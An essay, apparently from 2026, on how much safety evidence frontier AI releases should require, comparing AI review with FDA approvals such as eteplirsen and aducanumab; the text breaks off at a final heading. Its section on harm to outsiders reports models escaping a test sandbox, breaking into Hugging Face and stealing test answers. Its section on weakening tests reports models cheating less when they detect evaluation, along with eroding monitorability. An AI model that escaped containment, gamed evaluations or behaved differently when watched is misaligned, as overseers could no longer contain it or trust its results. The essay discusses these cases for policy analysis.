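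Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much weaker than that. It works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced work in computer security.
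2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

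Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out requiring a licence or any other official permission to release a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that an earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The classified tests cover only one kind of danger, and the order does not ask for tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or would resist its operators.

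The administration settled the details with the companies at the White House in early August and decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of them from people familiar with the talks. The review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but neither condition is clearly defined. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

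On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all three.

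An independent auditor would be an improvement, since most companies' frameworks had described outside oversight only as something to explore. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord also sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so an auditor could confirm that the controls work without asking whether a release is safe.

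### Evidence that the public can't see

The government now collects more evidence about frontier models than it did a year ago, but the public sees very little of it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skills could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass it.

In a September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but ask it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the review works (ARI, 2026). They warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

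Drug regulation suggests which parts of a safety review can stay secret and which should be public. The FDA also reads confidential company data, but anyone can look up the standard that a drug must meet, and when the agency approves a drug, the public knows that the agency thinks the drug met it. Outsiders don't know what standard the AI review uses or whether any model has failed to meet it. If the NSA found a model dangerous and the company released it anyway, the public might never learn of the finding.

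CAISI has already published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). If the government can publicly describe a Chinese model's cyber abilities without helping attackers, it can presumably do the same for an American one.

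Because the review is secret, critics cannot agree on whether it is too weak or too strong. Beyer thinks it lets everything through. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" run in secret. Either could be right, because a voluntary review can become compulsory in practice if companies fear what the government will do if they refuse. The government has other ways to restrict a model, such as the export order it placed on Claude Fable 5 ten days after the June order.

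A secret review can still lead to stronger evidence, because a developer that expects government experts to spend a month attacking its model has a reason to test it harder beforehand. But outsiders can't tell whether this is happening. If officials came under pressure to pass a model despite weak evidence, the public would have no rule to hold them to. For now, the review is better described as extra information for the government than as a higher standard of evidence.

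### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Patients and drug companies usually both want a drug approved, and the FDA can block it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was different because the seller set the limits and the government wanted them removed.

Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the military on terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January memorandum required all the department's contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

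On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred its contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have disagreed:

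- In California, a federal judge provisionally blocked one designation in March. In August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national security risk.

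The appeals court's decision stands for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

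The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't rely on software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company's managers decide how a country fights. But Anthropic's lawyer had a good reply, quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

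Only part of the dispute concerns evidence. Whether to put Americans under mass surveillance is a question of rights that no test of a model would settle. Whether to let AI kill without a human decision also depends on how reliable the model is, and the White House itself had written that such systems are hard to predict where lives are at stake. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier can't require proof of reliability before the military uses its model for a new purpose. Other suppliers have now seen how refusing such a contract can hurt a company.

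### How large the lead is

The United States has a narrow lead over China in AI. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best American models, and Nolan describes them as landing "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". This comparison covers only publicly available models. Leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders can't see what Chinese companies are holding back. The White House asserts in its Action Plan that America leads but does not say by how much.

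The size of the lead matters a great deal to the argument. Suppose that both countries are working towards a decisive system, and that nobody knows exactly how far apart they are. An estimated lead of six months might really be three or nine (a standard deviation of three months). The table shows how many percentage points a delay would add to the chance that the rival gets there first:

| Estimated lead | One month's delay | Three months' delay | Six months' delay |
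|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.4 | 34.1 | 68.3 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 13.6 | 47.7 |
| 12 months | less than 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

These figures are *q* in the earlier calculation. If a month of testing lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it is worth doing with a six-month lead only if the disaster would be more than 2.5 times as bad as losing. With a three-month lead, the disaster would have to be more than nine times as bad. With a year's lead, the month barely raises the chance of losing. The national security argument is thus weak for a country that is far ahead and strong for one that is barely ahead. It is also much stronger against a six-month pause than against the 30-day review that the government adopted.

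### Whether slower releases lose it

In the table, a month of testing delays the whole programme by a month. That is usually too pessimistic, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one, and its own researchers can use the current model before customers can. However, the confidential framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. A company that relies on its newest model for research would then lose research time as well as a month of sales.

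Releasing a model can even shrink the lead. Rivals can study a public model and train their own models on its answers. If a rival's spies steal the weights, that rival catches up at once, so rushing out a model before its security is ready could lose the advantage the developer was trying to protect.

Delay does more harm if the race is for customers. The White House wants the world to build on American technology, and a company or foreign government that adopts a Chinese model this winter may not switch when a better American one comes out in the spring. This is a good reason to want quick releases of ordinary products. But losing those customers is a commercial loss, much less serious than the disaster that made the argument persuasive.

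The White House's Action Plan says the dangers of American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will possess "in the near future". If so, the leading country has only some months before its rival has a similar system. It can use those months for defences and tests, which the country behind has no time for. If the leading country skips that work for fear that its rival will catch up, both will soon have a powerful model that nobody has tested properly.

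### Whether fear of a race creates one

The comparison with disease fails in one important respect, because a rival government can respond to what the United States does. The FDA's approval of AZT did not make HIV spread faster, but Chinese officials who read that the Pentagon regards testing as an obstacle have a reason to cut their own tests. American officials can then cite China's haste to justify moving even faster themselves.

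Kraus gives several examples of how the idea of a race changed policy in democracies. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the act to such models. In between, ChatGPT had become a sensation and the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that the costs of compliance "could kill Mistral". In 2025 NATO adopted a plan to "win the technology adoption race", in which it described some procedural risks as an inherent part of rapid adoption.

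However, the same history shows that the fear was often a response to real competition. American talk of a race grew after ChatGPT's release, and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Chinese companies would want to catch up with OpenAI whatever American officials wrote about them. It seems likely that the competition came first and the fear has made it harder to restrain. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), closing off one way to find out whether China would slow down too.

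### Keeping the lead by other means

Even if the lead is essential, the United States can protect it by slowing China instead of accepting thinner safety evidence. It already tries to do this by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Wilson Center, the Biden administration introduced the main controls to maintain and increase the American advantage over China.

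According to the table, the loss from a month's testing would fall from 9.4 points to 2.5 if the lead grew from three months to six. Chip controls would widen the lead without removing any tests. People who favour strict controls because they value the lead should therefore be more willing to allow time for testing when the controls work.

But the controls have gaps. In the Action Plan, the White House asks for better ways to check where chips end up and closer monitoring of countries through which they may be diverted. It also notes that the United States and its allies restrict the major machines for making chips but leave many of the machines' components unrestricted. The controls do nothing about Chinese models that anyone can already download, and China may see the controls as another hostile move in the race. They also take time to work, because Chinese companies can keep using the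 chips they already have.

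## The case for holding the bar

Waiting does harm, as patients, users, rival companies and national security officials all argue. Defenders of a high evidence bar reply that these groups leave out much of the harm from a false approval. An unproven drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, and a regulator can withdraw it if it fails, but a frontier model can harm people who never agreed to its use, sometimes permanently.

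Someone can therefore want a lower bar for drugs and a higher one for AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to want both. In June 2026 he proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models and suggested reforming the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Harm to people who never agreed

Few drugs injure anyone other than the person who takes them, but thalidomide injured the children of women who took it.

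AI models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how they reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs. Hugging Face contained the break-in without help, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing.

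The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cybersecurity tests "took sustained action against real people" that was not part of their task. AISI stopped its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls.

The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. He worries that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could do catastrophic damage.

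The break-in also happened during a company's own testing, and one of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Unlike an untested drug in a company's freezer, an untested model can harm outsiders while it is still in the laboratory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. An evidence bar that applies only at release comes too late for these risks. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that governments worldwide must restrict development itself.

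In the earlier calculation for a fatal disease, releasing a useless drug caused 200 deaths and delaying a good one caused 2,000, so early release required at least a 9 percent chance that the drug worked. That threshold rises if a bad product also kills bystanders. With 2,000 bystander deaths, it would be 2,200 / 4,200, or 52 percent. With 20,000, it would be 91 percent, however willing the patients were to take the risk.

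### Harm that nobody can undo

Withdrawing an unsafe drug protects future patients, though it comes too late for those the drug has already killed. A developer that has published a model's weights can't protect people even that much, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Suppose an AI model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and a year of tests would settle the question. The model would bring 10 units of benefit a year if safe and do 30 units of harm a year if unsafe. Releasing it before the tests brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units during that year. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units for each year the model would stay in use if it were unsafe. If the developer can recall the model as soon as the tests finish, early release is better, by 8 to 6. If a recall takes until 16 months after release, the expected gain and loss are equal. If the weights are public and the harm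 continues for ten years, the expected loss is 60 units, against the same gain of 8.

A developer that keeps its weights private can recall a model, but others may soon publish one with the same abilities. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if holding back a model gains only about half a year, that time is useful to people repairing software, as Project Glasswing's partners were.

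Even Anthropic, a cautious developer that did not sign a letter defending open-weight models, says it "has never advocated for a ban" on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Switching a model off also leaves attackers with any data already stolen and their knowledge of any software flaws it found. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a December 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risks for all organisations, which includes those that have never used one.

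### After the product is on sale

A company has less reason to look for problems with a product once the product is earning money, even if its scientists are just as honest as before. For example, a drug might be worth $1 billion to its maker, and a trial of it might cost $100 million and have an 80 percent chance of success. If approval depends on the trial, running it gains the company $700 million on average. If the drug is already on sale and would be withdrawn only if the trial failed, running the same trial loses the company $300 million on average.

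AI developers also have a great deal to lose. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on investors' belief in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race. His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

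AI companies do publish bad news about products they are selling. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more cases of worrying behaviour by its models and said the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But such disclosures do a developer little harm while it can go on selling. The incentive to avoid bad news matters most for a finding that would force a recall, and each developer decides how hard to look for one.

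### Tests that reveal less than they did

Developers can check an AI agent by watching its actions and by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. A second AI model often does the checking and may block actions that look harmful. A model is monitorable to the extent that such checks would catch it misbehaving.

In May 2026 AISI warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. It then tracked, during its own pre-release tests of frontier models, the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers still can't guarantee that their models will behave as intended, which makes oversight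 more important.

OpenAI's paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Improvements in a model's basic training strengthened the first ability, and later training could strengthen the second. Both are imperfect indicators, but the paper concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This weakens the case for releasing a model now and relying on monitoring to catch its faults later.

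Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Chinese models can do this too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when told that the task measured its behaviour. When the previous version was told the same thing, its rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

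Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the score substantially in the other. A test can therefore exaggerate a danger or hide it, and either error weakens the result as evidence.

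A developer can lower its bar this way without changing a single rule. Say it begins with a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Safe models pass its test nine times in ten, and dangerous models pass once in ten. After a pass, the chance of danger is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

If dangerous models begin to recognise the test and pass it six times in ten, a pass leaves a 14 percent chance that the model is dangerous, up from 2.7 percent. The developer would then be accepting about five times the risk with the same test and pass mark. To get back to 2.7 percent, it would need passes on six independent tests this weak, but the tests might not be independent, because a model that recognises one may well recognise the others. To keep the risk it accepts from rising, a developer needs more or better tests as models improve.

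### A slowdown that includes the rivals

These arguments do not address the objection that a company's competitors will release their models anyway. The direct answer is for all the companies to slow down together. In the earlier example of a careful company with a 1 percent risk and rivals with 4 percent, the careful company might have made its rivals more dangerous by stopping alone. If everyone waits, no rival gains an advantage, and researchers get time to reduce the combined 5 percent risk.

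Employees of the leading AI companies made this case in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main concern is automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

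The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Anthropic's staff made up nearly half of the first day's signatories, so the letter is better evidence of opinion at Anthropic than at Google, a much larger company.

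In September, Amodei followed the letter with a plan of his own. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

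1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

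Amodei would not stop companies from training models. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

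The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too little. Replying to Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need China's agreement. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiation. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

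Lifland's group also estimated how much time some milder measures would gain. The main one is a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to make its future models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying 14 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
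| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule stays in force as AI research speeds up. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, with other research continuing, comes to only two or three days. Even a 60-to-90-day wait therefore falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, although he would let a government agency extend the wait substantially.

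### Verification, competition law and entrenchment

A joint slowdown works only if each company can tell that the others are keeping to it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had proposed specific rules in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would require a company to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on running models for outside users and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on more capable models.

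Auditors inside the company would check these shares. They would not have to judge which research counts as safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent and so would have little reason to use it for advances that rivals could copy. Another rule would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

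These answers work well for American companies, which a law could force to admit auditors, but less well for China, where American auditors have no such power. Some experts propose something like nuclear arms control, but the letter's signatories themselves say the necessary tools don't exist yet. Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That would only reduce the problem, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

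Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This may be enough for a delay of months, but not for the many years Lifland wants.

The plan could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Defenders can answer that a law limiting every developer would need no exemption, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Until Congress passes such a law, the most cautious companies have to be careful about what they agree to with rivals.

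Critics also suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company helped shape the letter's wording. Karpf objects that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are effective only because the government can punish banks severely. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

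Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on the rule. If the rule halves everyone's speed, a company six months behind will need twelve months to reach the leader's present level. If it sets a ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. Defenders of a slowdown who want to show good faith could choose the ceiling. They still have no full answer to the objections that large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones and that the leaders influence how any rule is written.

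### The cost of a long delay

A slowdown would postpone real benefits, as Amodei acknowledges, but it would not have to reduce the use of existing models. Under the 70 percent rule, customers might even get more computing power than they do now. The delay would still hurt people whose diseases only a later model could help cure.

The many years of delay that Lifland has in mind would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. If a successful AI would prevent every death, about 7.6 percent of people would die because of a ten-year delay at the current death rate. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 7.6 percentage points.

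According to Trent, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts that chance above 10 percent within ten years. If it is 10 percent, the delay would have to remove about three quarters of the danger. If AI prevented only a quarter of deaths, the required reduction would fall to 1.9 percentage points. Hubinger could easily accept a ten-year delay on those terms, but someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent could not.

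## Whether patient pressure changed what the FDA accepted

Patients campaigned for several drugs that the FDA then approved on thin evidence, but that does not show that the campaigns caused the approvals. Officials may already have wanted to accept weaker evidence, the companies may have persuaded them, or Congress may have told them to be flexible. A campaign changed the decision only if the FDA would have decided differently on the same data without it.

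Nobody can rerun an FDA decision without patient pressure to see whether the outcome changes. But after two disputed approvals, of eteplirsen in 2016 and aducanumab in 2021, investigators questioned the officials involved and read their memos.

### Eteplirsen and its twelve patients

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from damage. They lose strength through childhood and adolescence and die early, usually when their breathing or heart fails. In 2016 no approved drug treated the disease. Sarepta Therapeutics had designed eteplirsen to make muscle cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene and produce a shortened protein that partly works. The drug suited about 13 percent of patients.

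Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, set out the evidence in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). Sarepta's main study had 12 patients, four on a lower dose, four on a higher dose and four on a placebo. After 24 weeks, the treated boys had done no better than the placebo group on the study's main measure, the distance they could walk in six minutes. The placebo group then also went on the drug, which ended the comparison. After about three and a half years on eteplirsen, the 12 boys' condition was indistinguishable from that of untreated patients elsewhere.

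Sarepta therefore needed dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint. A 2013 journal article had reported a large increase, based on the share of muscle fibres that contained any dystrophin, however little. Researchers later measured the quantity of dystrophin after 180 weeks of treatment and found an average gain of 0.93 percent of the normal level. In a second study, 12 patients with usable samples gained between 0.22 and 0.32 percent of normal in 48 weeks. That gain was statistically significant, so the drug probably had some effect on dystrophin. FDA officials disagreed about whether so little protein could help anyone.

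The agency's outside advisers met on 25 April 2016. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, had asked for a longer public session than usual, and boys with the disease and their families testified. The reviewers, worried that they would not have time to present the data, asked for a second day but did not get one. One reviewer thought that the advisers had forgotten the legal standard by the end of an emotional meeting. Ellis Unger, whose office was responsible for the review, later spoke of a "circus" atmosphere, according to Citeline's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent*.

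The advisers voted seven to six against accelerated approval. The consumer representative and the two patient representatives voted in favour, and the remaining members opposed it seven to three. On ordinary approval, the committee voted seven to three against, with three abstentions.

Woodcock had already "reached a different conclusion", and told the reviewers so nine days later. In June she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if the second study showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The result disappointed her, but in July she decided to approve eteplirsen. Unger appealed. He said five FDA offices, including the statisticians and the neurology reviewers, held that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose it studied (RAPS). Borio agreed with him about the data. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock,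 and the FDA approved the drug on 19 September.

### What the families' campaign changed

Unger believed the campaign had influenced Woodcock. Woodcock had directed the reviewers to join her at between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, often with boys and their parents in the room. One reviewer described the meetings as "intense", "personal" and "intimidating". The public and Congress also sent letters, many urging approval and some abusive. Unger and that reviewer told Borio's board, which examined the dispute, that Woodcock seemed focused on these outside pressures.

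Woodcock gave other reasons. She had long thought that the FDA's reviewers were too conservative about accelerated approval, and she had been leaning towards approving eteplirsen since 2014. She read the scientific literature as showing that small amounts of dystrophin, anywhere below 10 percent of normal, probably make a large difference to patients. Some specialists were also on her side. In July 2016, a group of Duchenne researchers and doctors who had studied the public data wrote to complain about the FDA's delay (UCLA (2016)).

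She also considered Sarepta's finances, telling the board that the company "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. Califf accepted her assurance that she had based her decision on the science, not the company's finances, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*.

Even if Woodcock's account is right in every detail, the campaign may have decided the outcome. The head of the drug centre does not normally take part in the early review of a single drug. Woodcock said that she became involved partly because of the public interest that the 2013 article had aroused. If she had stayed out, officials who wanted to refuse approval would have made the decision. So the families may not have changed anybody's mind, but they helped bring the drug to the attention of a senior official who already wanted a lower bar.

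The campaign also began from a false report, so many of the families were demanding a drug that seemed far better than it was. Unger and Woodcock came to agree that the 2013 findings were misleading and unreliable, and Unger wrote that Sarepta's press release about them had "raised wildly unrealistic expectations". BioSpace's *Sarepta's Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA's Criticism Uncovered* reports that in November 2016, with eteplirsen on sale at about $300,000 a year, Unger and Califf urged the journal to correct or retract the article.

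### Aducanumab and the late switch to amyloid

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data later showed that in one trial, patients on the high dose declined 23 percent more slowly than those on placebo, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. In the other trial, the p-value was 0.83, which is no evidence of benefit. Both figures appear in *Ignoring the Experts* (2022), a law student's critique of the approval.

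Biogen and some FDA officials thought the trial with the better results might be the accurate one. But choosing between trials after seeing the results weakens the evidence. If a useless drug needs to pass only one of two trials, its chance of passing by luck is about one in 20, double its chance in a single trial.

Staff of two House committees spent 18 months investigating the approval and read more than 500,000 pages of documents. Their findings are in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), from which most of these dates come:

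| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Biogen stops both trials |
| June 2019 | The FDA and Biogen agree to analyse the data together |
| 6 November 2020 | None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers recommends approval |
| 20 January 2021 | The Alzheimer's Association brings patients to speak to the head of the FDA's drug centre |
| 7 April 2021 | An internal FDA council responds unfavourably to ordinary approval |
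| 28 April 2021 | The FDA tells Biogen that it is considering accelerated approval |
| 7 June 2021 | The FDA grants accelerated approval, with amyloid as the surrogate |

The FDA spent nine months considering ordinary approval, which required Biogen to show that patients did better, and then switched to accelerated approval in three weeks. Accelerated approval had been listed as an option at the June 2019 meeting, but nobody seems to have pursued it, and the agency never asked its advisers about it. Outside experts complained that the FDA had given no earlier sign that it would accept amyloid as a surrogate. Three advisers resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

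The Alzheimer's Association had arranged the January meeting because it feared the advisers had not truly heard patients and carers. Six patients and two carers spoke to Patrizia Cavazzoni, then the drug centre's acting director, and answered questions about how much risk they would tolerate and whether they would take a drug with a small or temporary benefit. Pink Sheet's *Patient Support May Have Helped Push Aduhelm Toward Approval* quotes an unusually direct acknowledgement from the FDA's Peter Stein, who said after the approval that the agency had "heard very clearly from patients that they're willing to accept some uncertainty".

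Yet the House investigators found much more evidence of closeness to the company. FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. They wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers, and at one point the FDA asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it to the company's section. After the FDA's statisticians raised doubts about the data, their colleagues stopped inviting them to the joint meetings, and later gave them two or three days to comment on the briefing document. The agency's internal review called the joint document inappropriate given this disagreement, but found the earlier contacts with Biogen appropriate for a disease with such a large unmet need.

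The order of events suggests that patient pressure was a secondary cause. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, thought the better trial might be "a home run", and his staff were working closely with Biogen more than a year before the Alzheimer's Association's meeting. The setback that led to the switch came from inside the agency. When ordinary approval looked unlikely, the officials who favoured the drug could still take another route and cite what patients had told them as a reason.

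### How pressure reaches the agency

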